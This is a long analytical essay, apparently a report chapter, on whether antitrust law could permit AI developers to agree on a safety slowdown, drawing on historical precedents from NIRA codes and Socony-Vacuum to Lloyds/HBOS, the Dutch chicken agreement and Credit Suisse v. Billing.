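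But precaution would lead a judge worried about lasting collusion to ban the pause before it became a habit, and a judge worried about catastrophe to allow it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle for this sort of paralysis, since it requires action "even if the supporting evidence is speculative" and there may be speculative dangers on every side. Lianos answers that decision-makers should also count the dangers of the precaution, including the benefits people give up. Here, those dangers would include delayed medicines and the chance that a less careful developer gets ahead.

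The weak version could work in court if the companies had to meet a threshold before benefiting from it. They might have to produce evidence from people they do not control that the danger is real, that the pause would reduce it, and that the danger would not simply move to developers outside the agreement. If they did, the burden would shift to the subscriber to show that the pause would not help or that a milder measure would be enough. European courts already apply a low threshold of this kind to harm to competition. According to Lianos, they reject "purely hypothetical" effects but seem to accept anything more.

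The cement makers would fail at once. The three AI companies could prove part of their case, because METR's reviewers independently concluded that the models' limited ability was the main reason the risk was low. The companies have much less evidence that six months of research would make the next models safer, or that outsiders would not use the time to catch up. On the evidence from 2026, a blanket pause would probably fall short of the threshold. A pause that began when independent evaluators found that a model had crossed a warning level would have a better chance of meeting it.

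Lianos also favors precautions taken in steps, so that regulators can learn as they go. A judge could allow the pause for six months and require the companies to show what they had learned before extending it. But the judge would then have to decide whether the research had gone well enough and how much longer it should take. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that courts are badly suited to act as "central planners", even though the task there was only to set the terms on which telephone companies shared their networks.

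## The National Industrial Recovery Act codes: relief from ruinous competition

Railroads, coal mines and oil refiners once argued in American courts that intense competition in their industries would leave everyone worse off. The courts mostly refused to accept this "ruinous competition" as an excuse for fixing prices. In 1933, during the Great Depression, Congress sided with the companies and let whole industries write their own rules, with an exemption from antitrust law.

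### How competition could ruin an industry

The argument starts with fixed costs, which a company pays whether or not it sells anything. Suppose two railroads connect the same two cities. Each owes $1 million a year in interest on the money it borrowed to build its line, and carrying a ton of freight costs another $1. Shippers send a million tons a year. If the railroads split the traffic, each has to charge $3 a ton to cover its costs. But a railroad that charged $2.90 could take all the traffic and make $900,000, so its rival has to match the cut. Each railroad has the same reason to undercut the other at any price comfortably above $1. At $1.10 each loses $950,000 a year, but it keeps running because it would lose $1 million if it stopped.

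In many industries, losses drive some companies out and prices recover. But railroad track has no other use, and when a railroad goes bankrupt, a court-appointed receiver can keep the trains running for its creditors. The receiver only has to cover the running cost, so the price can stay near $1 until the other railroad fails too.

Low prices do not in themselves make society poorer. At $1.10 the two railroads are $1.9 million a year worse off than at $3, and shippers save the same amount. The price war is a success by the consumer welfare standard. Society is harmed later if the railroads stop replacing worn-out track or cut spending on something that customers can't see. If 10 cents of the running cost pays for brake inspections, a railroad that skips them can undercut its rival by 10 cents, and the rival then has to skip them too. Neither gains any traffic, shippers save 10 cents a ton,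 and train crews and people living near the tracks are in more danger.

Companies can cut safety like this in any industry where customers don't notice, even if fixed costs are low. High fixed costs make such cuts more likely because a company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in an accident.

### Railroads and coal mines in court

In 1889 a group of railroads operating west of the Missouri River agreed to set freight rates together. Members had to give notice before cutting a rate, and the group could fine violators up to $100. When the government sued, the railroads defended the agreement with much the same argument as in the example, including the point about receivers. They wanted to protect themselves from competition with one another, and said they charged only reasonable rates.

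The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Ass'n* (1897) admitted that this argument had "much force" as policy. But it doubted that anyone could say what rate was reasonable, and thought that allowing reasonable agreements would in practice let the railroads decide. It also doubted that the agreements worked. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, had reported that members' mental reservations were "more influential than the written stipulations". The majority accepted that its decision might end in disaster for the railroads, but said that only Congress could make an exception. The Court rejected a similar agreement among other railroads the following year in *Joint Traffic*.

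Even the lower-court judges who ruled for the railroads did not think competition made trains dangerous. In *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Ass'n* (1893), the Eighth Circuit wrote that self-interest spurs each independent railroad to offer "the safest and most rapid transportation". Congress was less confident that competition would keep railroads safe, and that same year it required air brakes and automatic couplers because workers were being crushed while joining cars by hand. The law dealt with the danger directly and left railroads free to compete on rates.

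The coal industry fared better. By the early 1930s, American mines could produce more than 700 million tons of soft coal a year, and customers wanted less than 500 million. Mines added to the glut because filling an order for one size of coal unavoidably produced other sizes, which they usually had nowhere to store. They loaded the extra coal onto railroad cars and shipped it unsold. If nobody bought it soon after it arrived, the railroad's charges for the waiting cars could exceed the coal's value, so the owner took almost any price. This "distress coal" pulled down the price of all other coal. Companies went bankrupt, and those that survived cut wages.

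In *Appalachian Coals* (March 1933), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed 137 producers in Virginia, West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee to sell their coal through a single agency, which would set the prices. The producers mined about 73 percent of the coal sold commercially from their region. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that when an industry collapses and unemployment mounts, "the wells of commerce go dry", and that the Sherman Act did not stop producers from making an honest effort to remove abuses.

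The decision was narrower than its language suggests. The producers sold most of their coal in distant markets full of competitors, and idle mines nearby could reopen if prices rose. Hughes therefore concluded that the agency could not fix the market price, and he let the trial court reopen the case if that proved wrong. An AI slowdown agreement could hardly be defended on this ground. Like the hypothetical six-month pause, it works only if outsiders can't easily supply what its members hold back, which requires the market power that the coal producers lacked.

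### How an industry wrote its own code

Three months after *Appalachian Coals*, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 16, 1933. Under the Act, a trade association could draft a "code of fair competition" for its industry and submit it to the president. The U.S. Supreme Court's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) lists what he had to find before approving it:

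- the association was truly representative and did not unfairly restrict membership;
- the code was not designed to promote monopoly or to oppress small businesses; and
- it would tend to serve the purposes of the Act, which were broad enough to cover almost anything that might help industry recover.

The president could add or remove terms, or impose a code on an industry that had not proposed one. In practice a new agency, the National Recovery Administration, negotiated the codes. An approved code bound every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it, and breaking it was a crime.

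Companies that followed a code were exempt from the antitrust laws. In return, every code had to guarantee workers the right to organize and bargain collectively, and employers had to follow its maximum hours and minimum pay. The first code, for cotton textiles, banned employing children under 16 and set a 40-hour week. It also limited each mill's machines to two 40-hour shifts a week, which helped workers less than it helped mill owners who wanted less cloth on the market.

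By 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries. Many banned sales below cost or required companies to publish their prices and wait several days before changing them. The oil code even gave each refinery a quota. The Act forbade codes that permitted monopolistic practices, but it exempted from antitrust law many agreements that courts would otherwise have condemned. The National Recovery Administration had a board to represent consumers, but trade associations usually had more influence over the codes.

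### The live poultry code

The code for New York City's live poultry trade, which Roosevelt approved in April 1934, shows how hard it could be to separate protection from market control. It banned the sale of unfit chickens, set minimum wages and maximum hours, and required dealers to report their prices and sales volumes. Under the code, butchers could choose a coop or half a coop of chickens but could not pick out individual birds, except to reject culls.

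That last rule protected dealers from being left with the scrawniest birds, which they might have had to sell cheaply. But butchers check quality by choosing individual birds, so the rule took away one of the ways customers could get good chickens, even though the code promised them healthy ones.

The Schechter brothers ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. Prosecutors accused them of breaking the rules on wages and hours, letting customers choose individual birds, selling to unlicensed dealers, filing false reports and selling an unfit chicken. The last accusation gave the "sick chicken case" its name. A jury convicted the brothers of conspiracy and on eighteen other counts.

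On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. It held that Congress had given the president "virtually unfettered" power to make laws for industry, and that letting trade associations make them would be "utterly inconsistent" with the Constitution. It also held that the Schechters' sales were local business beyond the reach of federal law, even though most of their chickens came from other states. It rejected the argument that an economic crisis enlarged the government's powers. The justices did not consider whether the poultry code made anyone safer, because even a good safety rule would have failed on these grounds.

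The Court has since read Congress's power over commerce much more broadly, so a federal law on AI would probably survive the second objection. The first would still matter if Congress let AI companies write binding rules for themselves and their competitors.

### What the codes did

The codes raised some prices quickly. Crude oil cost 25 cents a barrel on June 1, 1933, and about a dollar by late September. But high prices made cheating profitable. Texas producers kept pumping more oil than their legal limits allowed, and refiners turned this "hot oil" into cheap gasoline. The government approved four programs under which the big oil companies bought up surplus gasoline, but by the fall of 1934 the wholesale market was again close to collapse. Lumber mills undercut their minimum prices so widely that the government suspended those prices that December.

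Enforcement could be harsh when it happened. In 1934, under a state version of the system, a Jersey City judge sentenced a tailor named Jacob Maged to jail for charging 35 cents to press a suit when the code required 40.

The best-known estimate of the overall damage comes from Cole and Ohanian's *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004). They estimated what prices and wages would have been without Roosevelt's policies by adjusting 1929 levels for productivity. In the three years after the Act passed, wages in 11 industries averaged 25 percent above those estimates, and prices in 19 industries averaged 23 percent above them. Customers bought less, and companies hired fewer people. Cole and Ohanian concluded that such policies prolonged the Depression by about seven years, according to Reason's *A Newer Deal* (2009).

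The Act lasted less than two years. Cole and Ohanian argue that its effects continued because the government brought few antitrust cases afterwards and a new labor law in 1935 strengthened unions. In an early draft, they found that the main damage came from letting companies collude only if they paid high wages, and not from "collusion per se". On that account, the wage requirement, which was meant to benefit people other than the companies, was the most harmful part of the bargain.

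The economist Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion in "Was the New Deal Contractionary?" (2012). He saw a strong recovery in the same years. Output grew 39 percent from 1933 to 1937, faster than in any other four peacetime years in US history, although it remained well below what the economy could have produced. In his model, the codes helped by ending the expectation that prices would keep falling. Interest rates were already close to zero and could not fall much further, but people who expect prices to rise still have more reason to borrow and spend now, because they will repay their loans with dollars that buy less.

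Papadimitriou and Hannsgen also doubt, in *The New New Deal Fracas*, that the Act did much to prolong the Depression. Cole and Ohanian have good evidence that wages and prices were unusually high, but estimates of how much this slowed the recovery depend heavily on the model. Eggertsson's mechanism is plausible for an economy that had just been through severe deflation.

If Eggertsson is right, the codes had a large out-of-market benefit. A higher price for lumber hurt people who bought lumber, but it could help the rest of the country by changing everyone's expectations about prices. A judge applying the consumer welfare standard to one code at a time would have condemned nearly all of them, even if together they had ended the Depression. The dispute also suggests that a judge might learn little from evidence on an AI slowdown, since economists with decades of data still disagree about whether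 the codes, which covered most of the economy, helped or hurt.

### Socony-Vacuum

Several large oil companies kept buying up surplus gasoline for well over a year after the Act and its codes ended. Small refiners had little storage and sold their extra gasoline for whatever they could get, much as the coal mines had sold distress coal. Early in 1935, the big companies began meeting every month to decide which of them would buy from which refiner. They paid the market price but bought enough of the surplus to keep that price up. They never obtained formal approval under the Act.

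The companies had been through a crisis. Crude oil had at one point fallen to 10 or 15 cents a barrel after the discovery of a huge field in East Texas. About 40 percent of the country's known reserves lay under old wells that were expensive to pump. If low prices forced the owners to abandon them, changes underground could make the oil permanently unrecoverable. This part of the argument therefore concerned the country's oil supply as well as the companies' profits.

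In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to excuse price fixing. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that Congress had not allowed "the age-old cry of ruinous competition" as a defense. He reasoned that if judges considered whether an industry's troubles were genuine, they would have to decide whether prices were reasonable in every case, and a reasonable price today might be unreasonable tomorrow. He distinguished *Appalachian Coals* because the plan in that case had not been designed to control market prices. *Appalachian Coals* has since been of little use to companies that fix prices.

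The oil companies also said that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. Douglas replied that even if officials had "winked at" the program, companies could get immunity only by the method Congress had specified. For the same reason, a signing ceremony at the White House or a friendly conversation with a regulator does not protect AI companies from an antitrust suit.

### How the AI argument differs

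AI developers have costs somewhat like those of railroads. They spend heavily to train a model before anyone pays to use it, and serving one more customer costs comparatively little. A price war could therefore keep them from recovering their training costs. But the executives who endorsed a slowdown in September 2026 were worried about the speed of progress and did not ask for relief from low prices.

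In coal and oil, low prices were the problem, so the remedy had to raise them. AI companies could instead agree on timing and still compete on price. In one economic model of the AI race, fixing prices could even make companies rush more.

*Socony-Vacuum* could still be used against AI companies that agree to delay a new model. The Court held that buying up supply to support the market was price fixing, even though the oil companies had not agreed on a particular price. A subscriber could argue that a new AI model usually forces companies to charge less for older ones, so an agreement to delay it keeps those prices up. The AI companies could answer that they never aimed to raise prices, whereas the oil companies had organized their purchases for that purpose. If a court accepted this, the AI companies would have a better chance of avoiding the per se rule, though they would still have to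 justify the delay.

The two arguments also differ in who would be protected. Railroads and refiners mainly wanted relief from their own losses, although their workers and the towns around them suffered too. A slowdown agreement is meant to protect bystanders, which may make its members seem less self-interested but weakens their case under the consumer welfare standard. Shippers needed the railroads and could in principle have gained from an agreement that kept them running, whereas AI subscribers would get only a small share of the protection from a slowdown.

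The coal producers could prove their industry was in distress by counting idle mines, bankruptcies and wage cuts. AI companies can point to some harmful incidents, but they cannot measure the risk of catastrophe this way. On the other hand, most of the harm from ruinous competition was reversible. A bankrupt railroad could keep running under new owners, and a closed mine could reopen. The abandoned oil wells were an exception, but they threatened a much smaller loss than an AI catastrophe would.

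Congress could still grant AI companies an antitrust exemption, and the coal industry offers a better model than the 1933 codes. Under a 1937 statute, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, but a public commission set them. The Supreme Court upheld this two weeks after *Socony-Vacuum*, because the industry no longer had the power to make law. An AI statute could similarly let developers propose a testing period or a delay while a public agency made the decision. The agency would also have to hear from people outside the industry, or a safety rule might be adopted alongside unrelated trade restrictions, like the poultry code's ban on customers choosing their own chickens.

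## Lloyds/HBOS and the Dutch chicken agreement: public interest in competition law

The US coal statute of 1937 let a public commission set prices that competition would not have produced, but only for coal. Some European laws allow similar trade-offs in any industry. A public-interest override is a legal power, usually held by a government minister, to approve anticompetitive conduct for a stated reason other than competition. Competition authorities can also count some wider benefits when they decide whether an agreement is legal.

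In 2008, the UK government used a public interest override to let Lloyds and HBOS merge during the financial crisis. This is probably the closest precedent for letting a systemic risk outweigh competition. In the Dutch chicken agreement case, the competition authority calculated the benefits and costs itself.

### A bank merger in a crisis

On September 18, 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers failed, Lloyds TSB announced that it would buy HBOS, the UK's largest mortgage lender. HBOS depended heavily on borrowing from other financial institutions, which were losing confidence in it. In 2001 the government had blocked Lloyds TSB from buying a smaller bank, Abbey National. According to Finextra's *Hewitt vetoes Lloyds/TSB Abbey merger*, the minister who vetoed that deal expected it to raise prices and reduce innovation in personal current accounts (checking accounts) and small-business banking.

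Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) looked at mergers first and sent doubtful ones to the Competition Commission, which could take 24 weeks to investigate. The business secretary could intervene only on the public-interest grounds in section 58 of the Act, which then covered national security and the media. But the Act let him intervene on a ground that he thought *ought* to be on the list, as long as he then asked Parliament to add it. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State* (2008) describes how the government did this in six weeks:

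- On September 18, the business secretary, John Hutton, told the OFT that financial stability might be relevant and asked for a report by October 24.
- On October 7, the government asked Parliament to add "maintaining the stability of the UK financial system" to section 58.
- The House of Lords agreed on October 16 and the House of Commons on October 22.
- On October 24, the new ground took effect and the OFT delivered its report.
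- On October 31, Hutton's successor, Peter Mandelson, cleared the merger without sending it to the Competition Commission.

The OFT's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) found a "realistic prospect" that the merger would substantially lessen competition in current accounts, small-business banking and mortgages. A realistic prospect can be less than 50 percent, and the OFT accepted that the Competition Commission might disagree about the first two markets. It was less worried about mortgages, but said that wrongly clearing the merger would be very harmful even if the risk of a mistake was low, because mortgages are so important to the British economy. The merged bank would have about 25 percent of personal accounts and 28 percent of the mortgage market, according to the BBC's *Lloyds TSB's HBOS deal is cleared* (2008).

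Mandelson had to accept the OFT's findings on competition. Under the Act, a loss of competition counts against the public interest unless a listed ground justifies it, and financial stability was the only ground he could weigh against that loss. He relied on advice from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks. His conclusion, as quoted by the Competition Appeal Tribunal, gives no figure for the loss of competition or the benefit to financial stability.

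### Was the merger still necessary?

The case for the merger changed while officials were reviewing the deal. On October 8, the government announced a £500 billion rescue package for the banking system. Five days later, it said it would invest £37 billion in Royal Bank of Scotland and, if they merged, in Lloyds TSB and HBOS. The OFT thought it unrealistic to expect the government to let HBOS fail. Without the merger, it expected the government to support HBOS for a while and then sell it or leave it independent.

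The merger's benefit was therefore only the stability it added to a rescue, not the whole cost of a collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collapse would cost the country £200 billion and that the merger would cost customers £5 billion over ten years. If there is no rescue and the merger cuts the chance of a collapse from 10 to 2 percent, it is worth £16 billion and the override is justified. If a rescue has already cut the chance to 3 percent, lowering it to 2 percent is worth only £2 billion, and the override is a mistake.

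The Treasury and the two regulators told Mandelson that HBOS needed the merger as well as the money. They may have been right, since nobody knew in October 2008 whether the rescue would work. But the government had made its investment in HBOS conditional on the merger, so it had removed the obvious alternative of investing without one. A government could do the same with AI by declining to regulate developers and then approving a slowdown agreement because no regulation exists.

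### The court challenge

Six people in Scotland, who called themselves the Merger Action Group, asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to overturn Mandelson's decision. All six banked with HBOS, and one owned shares in it. They applied on the last day allowed. The judges heard the case on December 8 and 9 and ruled on December 10, two days before HBOS shareholders were due to vote on the deal.

The group argued that the government had made up its mind in advance. On the day of the merger announcement, Alistair Darling, the finance minister, had told BBC radio that "we will waive the competition requirements in relation to these two banks". Only the business secretary could approve the merger on public-interest grounds. The judges agreed that the government had strongly favored the merger, but found that Mandelson had made his own decision after considering the evidence. They relied on a senior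 official's account of the process, which the group did not dispute.

The judges could rule only on whether the decision was lawful, not on whether it was correct. They did not consider whether the merger would make the financial system safer, and the group did not ask them to.

Only a "person aggrieved" could bring a challenge, and the group's six members could not show that the merger affected them differently from millions of other bank customers. The judges called their position borderline but let them proceed because the circumstances were "wholly exceptional". This rule would matter for an AI override, because catastrophic risk threatens bystanders in much the same way as everyone else. If a court required challengers to show a special injury, AI companies that wanted to join an agreement could challenge a refusal to allow it, but bystanders might be unable to challenge an approval.

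### What happened to the bank

The merger went through in January 2009. HBOS turned out to have lost more than £10 billion before tax in 2008, mostly because of bad loans. The government put about £20 billion into the merged bank and initially held about 43 percent of it. Shareholders of Lloyds TSB, which had looked like the stronger partner, bore much of the cost of HBOS's bad loans after the merger.

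In November 2009, the Bank of England revealed that it had secretly lent HBOS as much as £25.4 billion at one time. HBOS still owed some of this money when the judges ruled. The loans support the government's view that HBOS was in serious danger. Because they were secret, outsiders could not have properly assessed the case for the merger at the time.

HBOS did not collapse, and by the time the government sold its last shares in the merged bank in 2017, it had received about £900 million more in total than it had paid, before counting the cost of borrowing the money. It is hard to say how much the merger contributed to this success because the government's rescue happened at the same time.

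The government did less to protect competition. Lloyds TSB had not offered the OFT any concessions, such as selling branches, and Mandelson did not demand any. He asked the OFT to keep the markets under review, according to *Mandelson seals HBOS/Lloyds deal*. The European Commission later made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches as a condition of approving the state aid, and these became a separate bank, TSB. The merger itself remained in place after the panic that had justified it ended.

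### German bearings and the environment

In Germany, the economics minister can approve a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has banned if the merger's benefits to the whole economy outweigh the loss of competition, or if there is an overriding public interest. The Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, gives an opinion first, but the minister doesn't have to follow it.

In January 2019, the Cartel Office banned a joint venture between the Austrian company Miba and the German company Zollern. Both make plain bearings, which support the rotating shafts of engines and other machines. Miba was to hold 74.9 percent of the venture and Zollern the rest, according to Linklaters' *German Federal Minister of Economics and Energy overrides the prohibition*. Germany's economics minister, Peter Altmaier, approved the venture that August on environmental grounds.

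The German government defended the approval in *Umstände der Ministererlaubnis im Verfahren Miba/Zollern*, an answer to members of parliament. Miba and Zollern used different methods of coating bearings and could combine them to develop new products for renewable energy. Altmaier thought this outweighed the loss of competition, which he considered small. He rejected the companies' other argument, that the deal would save jobs, because they had not shown that Zollern's bearings business would otherwise close. He required the companies to invest €50 million in the venture within five years.

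The evidence for the environmental benefit was thin. When members of parliament asked what share of the companies' bearings went into renewable energy, the government gave no figure, because some of the relevant products did not exist yet. The Monopolies Commission had advised against approval and afterwards criticized the conditions as too imprecise, according to MLex's *Zollern-Miba JV approval attracts criticism from German monopolies commission* (2019). The companies could meet a requirement to spend €50 million without inventing a better bearing. A promise by AI companies to do safety research during a pause would have the same weakness.

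Earlier German cases are also a reason for caution. In *Der Ministererlaubnis-Fall Miba/Zollern*, the economists Budzinski and Stöhr cite their own review of 22 previous applications for ministerial approval. They found that most of the promised public benefits either did not appear or did not depend on the merger.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013, Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed to replace the cheapest supermarket chicken by 2020 with what they called the Chicken of Tomorrow. It would come from slower-growing birds that lived about 45 days instead of 40. Farmers would keep 19 birds per square meter instead of 21 and give them at least six hours of continuous darkness a day. The supermarkets sold about 95 percent of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so anyone who wanted the old kind would mostly have had to buy it from a butcher or a market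 stall.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, known as ACM, used the agreement to show companies how it would apply the law. It found that the agreement restricted competition because it took away a product that many people bought. Under Dutch and European law, however, such an agreement is still legal if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
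- buyers receive a fair share of the benefits;
- the restriction is necessary to achieve them; and
- enough competition remains.

ACM used an online survey of more than 1,600 people to measure what the improvements were worth to buyers. *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015) explains the method with a simplified example. People choose between ordinary chicken at €8 a kilo and chicken from birds with better lives at €10. Anyone who picks the second would pay at least €2 a kilo for the improvement. By varying the prices and living conditions over many questions, economists can estimate what each feature is worth.

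| Effect of the agreement | Euros per kilo of chicken breast |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | +0.68 |
| Environment | +0.14 |
| Public health | 0 |
| Added cost, passed on in full to buyers | −1.46 |
| Net effect on buyers | −0.64 |

The chicken agreement failed because buyers would have paid €1.46 for benefits they valued at 82 cents. ACM gave public health no weight because farmers were already on course to meet the target for using fewer antibiotics. It therefore compared the agreement with what would have happened without it, which was also the comparison that mattered in the HBOS case.

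ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary. The supermarkets feared that whoever switched first would lose customers, but ACM pointed out that they already competed to sell chicken raised to higher standards. Van der Veer replied that those were niche products for people who cared less about price. If only one supermarket replaced its cheapest chicken, it might still lose many customers.

The supermarkets dropped the plan and then improved their chicken anyway. By 2020 nearly all the chicken they sold came from birds kept in better conditions than the agreement would have required, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*. The market share of chicken with an independent welfare label almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. This is good evidence that the agreement was unnecessary, although campaigners had pressed the supermarkets hard, and the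 failed plan may have reassured each supermarket that the others would switch too. AI subscribers, however, have no label that reliably shows which developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

### What a willingness-to-pay survey leaves out

In this case the chickens were the bystanders. ACM counted their welfare only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it, so if shoppers had cared nothing about chickens, ACM would have placed no value on improving the birds' lives. If a bird provides half a kilo of breast meat, the agreement would have cost buyers a net 32 cents per bird. Anyone who thought the improvement in a chicken's life was worth at least 32 cents more than shoppers were willing to pay for it should have supported the agreement.

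In the survey, shoppers said they would pay almost €12 extra per kilo for chicken with one star from the Better Life label, which has stricter standards. That was more than such chicken cost in the shops, yet few people bought it. ACM took this as a sign that shoppers needed better information, but some may have promised more in the survey than they would spend at the checkout. Van der Veer worried that this approach would favor well-known causes, because people won't pay for an improvement they have never heard of.

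A similar survey about AI would have to ask people whether they would accept a $60 price increase for *everyone*. In the earlier free-rider example, a customer's own $60 payment bought that customer protection worth a hundredth of a cent, but the same payment by every customer gave each of them protection worth $1,000. If the survey asked people to choose between two chatbots, as ACM's survey did with two chickens, it would measure only the smaller value. Even with the right question, the answers might be unreliable, since people often give much the same answer whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

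### Collective benefits under the 2023 guidelines

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors recognize "collective benefits", such as cleaner air, that do not depend on what buyers care about. The cooperating companies must show who benefits and that this group overlaps substantially with the people who buy the product. The law firm Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* explains that the buyers must also be fully compensated for their losses.

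The guidelines use fuel and cotton to illustrate the overlap. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can count. Europeans who buy clothes made from cotton grown with less fertilizer and water do not live near the cotton fields, so the local environmental benefits do not count.

Everyone, including subscribers, would benefit from a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, so the overlap should be easy to prove. The requirement to compensate buyers is harder to meet. The table compares the benefits a court or agency could count from the slowdown agreement that cost 50 million subscribers $3 billion, with each life valued at $10 million.

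| Whose protection counts | Risk falls by 1 in a million | Risk falls by 10 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, the likely US approach | $0: fails | $0: fails |
| Subscribers', the Commission's approach | $0.5 billion: fails | $5 billion: passes |
| Everyone's | $80 billion: passes | $800 billion: passes |

The Commission's approach is thus more generous than the US bar on out-of-market benefits, but it leaves out more than 99 percent of the people protected. Dutch and British regulators have been willing to go further, according to Linklaters' *Baby steps*. Under British guidance from October 2023, companies that cooperate to fight climate change can count the benefits to all UK consumers, not only people who buy the product. A similar rule for AI would count benefits to British bystanders but not to foreign ones.

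It is unclear whether the Commission would treat AI safety as a sustainability goal. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission's definition includes social development and human rights. The Commission also accepts that cooperation may be needed where regulation has left a market failure uncorrected, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023). AI companies would therefore have to show what the EU's AI Act leaves uncorrected. The law firm Mills & Reeve warns that using a sustainability agreement to disguise limits on innovation is a serious breach. A slowdown agreement would limit innovation openly, but that might not make it any more acceptable.

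### Designing an override for AI

A narrow ground for overriding competition law works better than a general appeal to the public interest. Mandelson could consider only financial stability, while the German minister can accept almost any important public interest. An AI override could use a definition of catastrophic risk like the one in California's SB 53, which would exclude arguments about jobs or national champions. Legislators should ideally write the ground before any companies need it. The UK added its ground while a merger was awaiting approval, which was quick but made the law look like a favor to two banks.

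The UK's section 58 covers only mergers, but ministers can exempt agreements under a different law for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they let supermarkets coordinate on stock, staff and deliveries. The supermarkets could not share cost or price information, and they had to notify the government of their agreements. The government ended the exemption that October. The exemption is a better model for a slowdown agreement than a bank merger, because the companies stayed separate and the government could easily withdraw it.

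Any AI exemption should also expire unless the government renews it. Renewal could depend on outside evaluators confirming that the companies had done the promised safety work. The government also needs a deadline for deciding applications, since companies might otherwise begin to cooperate while they wait. In Germany, an application normally counts as refused if the minister has not decided within six months.

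The people who assess the facts should not make the final choice. In the HBOS case, an independent agency assessed the harm to competition, and the minister could not change its findings. But the evidence on financial stability came from bodies that supported the merger, including the Treasury, which was also arranging the rescue. For AI, a technical agency with no stake in the companies should assess how much an agreement would reduce the risk, compared with the best alternative. An elected minister could then make the value judgment about whether the reduction was worth the delay.

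ACM published its figures, so anyone could see why the chicken agreement failed and which assumption would have to change for it to pass. Mandelson and Altmaier gave reasons that were much harder to check. A minister facing an emergency may have to act on weaker evidence than ACM had, but can still publish a range of estimates and say what would change the decision. If some evidence has to stay secret, as the loans to HBOS did, independent experts should see it before the decision and the public later.

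Courts can quickly check the process behind a minister's decision, as the two-day hearing in the HBOS case showed. They should not have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but they could require the minister to explain any disagreement with the expert agency. Since 2017, German law has required ministers to explain why they reject the Monopolies Commission's advice. Bystanders should also be able to sue, because the companies have no reason to challenge an approval they asked for.

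Overrides also attract lobbying. The head of Zollern publicly warned of consequences for its German sites if Altmaier refused, and AI companies could similarly threaten to move abroad. In 2016 another German economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, let the supermarket chain Edeka take over a rival, Kaiser's Tengelmann, to save jobs. The Monopolies Commission had advised against it, according to the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung's *Die Ministererlaubnis und die Fusion Edeka mit Kaiser's Tengelmann* (2016). A court in Düsseldorf suspended the approval, partly because Gabriel had held private talks with the heads of the two companies and left out a competing bidder, Rewe. Gabriel denied any bias. Rewe later dropped its legal challenge in return for some of the stores, and the takeover went ahead. Shoppers had no part in the settlement. For an AI override, a public record of the minister's meetings would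 make such talks harder to hide, and a public hearing would give bystanders a chance to object before the companies reached a deal.

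## Credit Suisse v. Billing: leaving risk to a safety regulator

Governments could also assign catastrophic risk to a specialist agency instead of competition authorities or ministers. US courts sometimes dismiss antitrust suits that would interfere with the work of an agency that already regulates the industry. A leading example, Credit Suisse v. Billing, involved the sale of new shares in technology companies.

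### Sixty investors against ten banks

When a company first sells shares to the public, several investment banks usually form a group to market them. The banks ask investors how many shares they would buy at various prices, agree on a price with the company, buy all the shares at a discount and resell them at that price. In most industries this would look like price fixing, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, treats it as a normal way to raise money.

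In January 2002, 60 investors sued ten leading investment banks under antitrust law over share sales by several hundred technology companies. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), the investors alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular new shares only to buyers who promised to buy more of the same shares later at rising prices, buy less attractive shares, or pay unusually high commissions on later trades.

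The banks replied that securities law left no room for an antitrust suit. Congress had not settled the point expressly, so the Court asked whether the two bodies of law were "clearly incompatible". It drew four considerations from its earlier cases:

- the regulator has legal authority to supervise the conduct;
- it uses that authority;
- applying both bodies of law could produce conflicting rules; and
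- the conduct is central to what the regulator oversees.

The only serious dispute was over whether antitrust law conflicted with securities law. The investors argued that it did not, because the SEC itself had already disapproved of the practices. The Court accepted that the SEC had disapproved of them but still ruled for the banks.

### Conflicting commands

The Court's main worry was that juries would punish banks for conduct the SEC allows. In an example from the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a bank may ask investors how many shares they hope to own in three to six months, but may not ask them for orders to buy more as soon as trading begins. A single ambiguous conversation could be evidence of either. Dozens of courts might judge similar conversations differently, and a bank that lost would pay triple damages. Banks would therefore avoid useful conversations that the SEC permits.

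The Court also saw little need for antitrust suits. The SEC was enforcing its own rules, investors could sue for damages under securities law, and Congress had told the SEC to consider competition when it made rules.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the securities statutes preserve "any and all" other legal remedies, which would include antitrust suits. His was the plainer reading of the text, but the majority's practical concern could easily arise in AI. Suppose a regulator let developers warn one another about dangerous test results but banned them from discussing release dates. A developer who told a rival, "Our model failed the test, so we can't release it before March," would be giving a permitted warning and discussing a release date in the same sentence.

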